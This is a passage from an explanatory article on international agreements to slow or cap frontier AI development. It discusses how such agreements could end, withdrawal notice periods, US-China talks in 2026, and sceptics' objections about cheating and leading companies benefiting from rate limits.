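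### Deciding when the limit ends

OpenAI has called for shared standards on when development "should slow or stop". Parties to an agreement also need to know when development can speed up again. Finke looked at treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, the climate and the ozone layer, and found that none set conditions for ending once it had achieved its purpose. Their exit rules were mainly for members that wanted to leave early.

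An agreement with a fixed end date is easy to verify, but developers could spend the last months preparing to race as soon as it expired. The parties could instead ask a council of experts to decide when AI is safe enough. Governments might then disagree with the council about which dangers matter most, or see its power as a threat to their sovereignty. The parties could also require something more specific, such as a mathematical proof that a system meets certain safety requirements. This would be easier to check but might leave out the most important risks, and companies would have a strong incentive to satisfy the condition's wording rather than its purpose.

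Finke recommends combining a fixed-period agreement with an organisation, set up by the parties at the start, that would work out the conditions for what comes next. This lets states sign before anyone knows how to tell that advanced AI is safe. It also postpones the hardest argument, and a state that dislikes the organisation's conditions could still leave.

Finke's proposed agreement would let states withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. Finke chose this period because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about that long, so members would have time to respond if an outsider began building one. The period is shorter than those in most of the 86 international agreements in a study Finke cites. A longer notice period would make sudden exits harder, but a government that feared falling behind would be more tempted to cheat than to wait.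 States may also disagree about whether a member has left. The United Nations still does not recognise North Korea's withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

### How far governments have gone

The United States and China have started to talk about AI but have not agreed on a limit. After President Xi's state visit in September 2026, the US government announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to Axios. Amodei welcomed the channel. It could stop one government from mistaking an accident for an attack, but it would not slow AI development in either country.

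Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements released after the talks.

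Trump remains opposed to most measures that would slow American companies. According to Reuters, he said in early November that he didn't mind guardrails, as long as they didn't leave the United States far behind China. Later that month, Bloomberg reported that he told foreign leaders, "we oppose any form of robust regulation". A joint limit could in principle meet his condition about China, since both countries would slow down, but it would still require the kind of regulation he says he opposes.

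### The sceptics' case

Many sceptics expect somebody to break an agreement. The temptation would be greatest when AI was close to improving itself, because even a short secret lead might then be decisive. Supporters can reply that an agreement could work without making cheating impossible. If a cheater can use only a small fraction of the chips it would otherwise have, and risks losing its supply, cheating may be too slow to be worthwhile. The 2025 drafters believed their rules would be enough if states adopted them at once, but admitted that the political will did not exist. Since then, chips have spread and methods have improved, which strengthens the sceptics' argument.

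A related objection is that an agreement would bind only careful developers. This is a serious problem for voluntary promises like the White House accord, since a reckless company can refuse to sign or can leave when a promise becomes inconvenient. Laws solve this problem within a country. Internationally, the drafters think the United States and China could persuade most other states to join by offering security and access to AI, and could sanction the rest. This plan is plausible while the chip supply depends on a few companies, but it assumes that the two rivals would act together against their own allies.

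Karpf argues that leading companies should not be trusted to regulate themselves. Anthropic was already winning the commercial race when Amodei called for pacing, and it was about to sell shares to the public. Amodei's own argument partly supports this distrust, since he says coordinated pacing would let developers do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

A limit on the rate of AI progress protects the leading company more than a ceiling on capability does. Suppose the leader scores 100 on some measure of capability and a rival scores 80. If nobody may go above 110, the leader soon has to stop and the rival can catch up. If each may improve by at most 10 points a year, the leader can stay 20 points ahead for as long as the rule lasts. A leader that calls for a limit on the rate therefore has more to gain than one that accepts a ceiling. Paying for audits and evaluators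 is also harder for small firms, unless the rules exempt small training runs.

Countries face the same choice. The 2025 draft sets a ceiling and acknowledges that the United States would give up its technological lead. But it would give the United States and China control of the agreement, and other countries may not want to leave the future of AI to the two governments that raced to build it. The council could admit more members if they were powerful or had special leverage over AI development, but most countries would not qualify.
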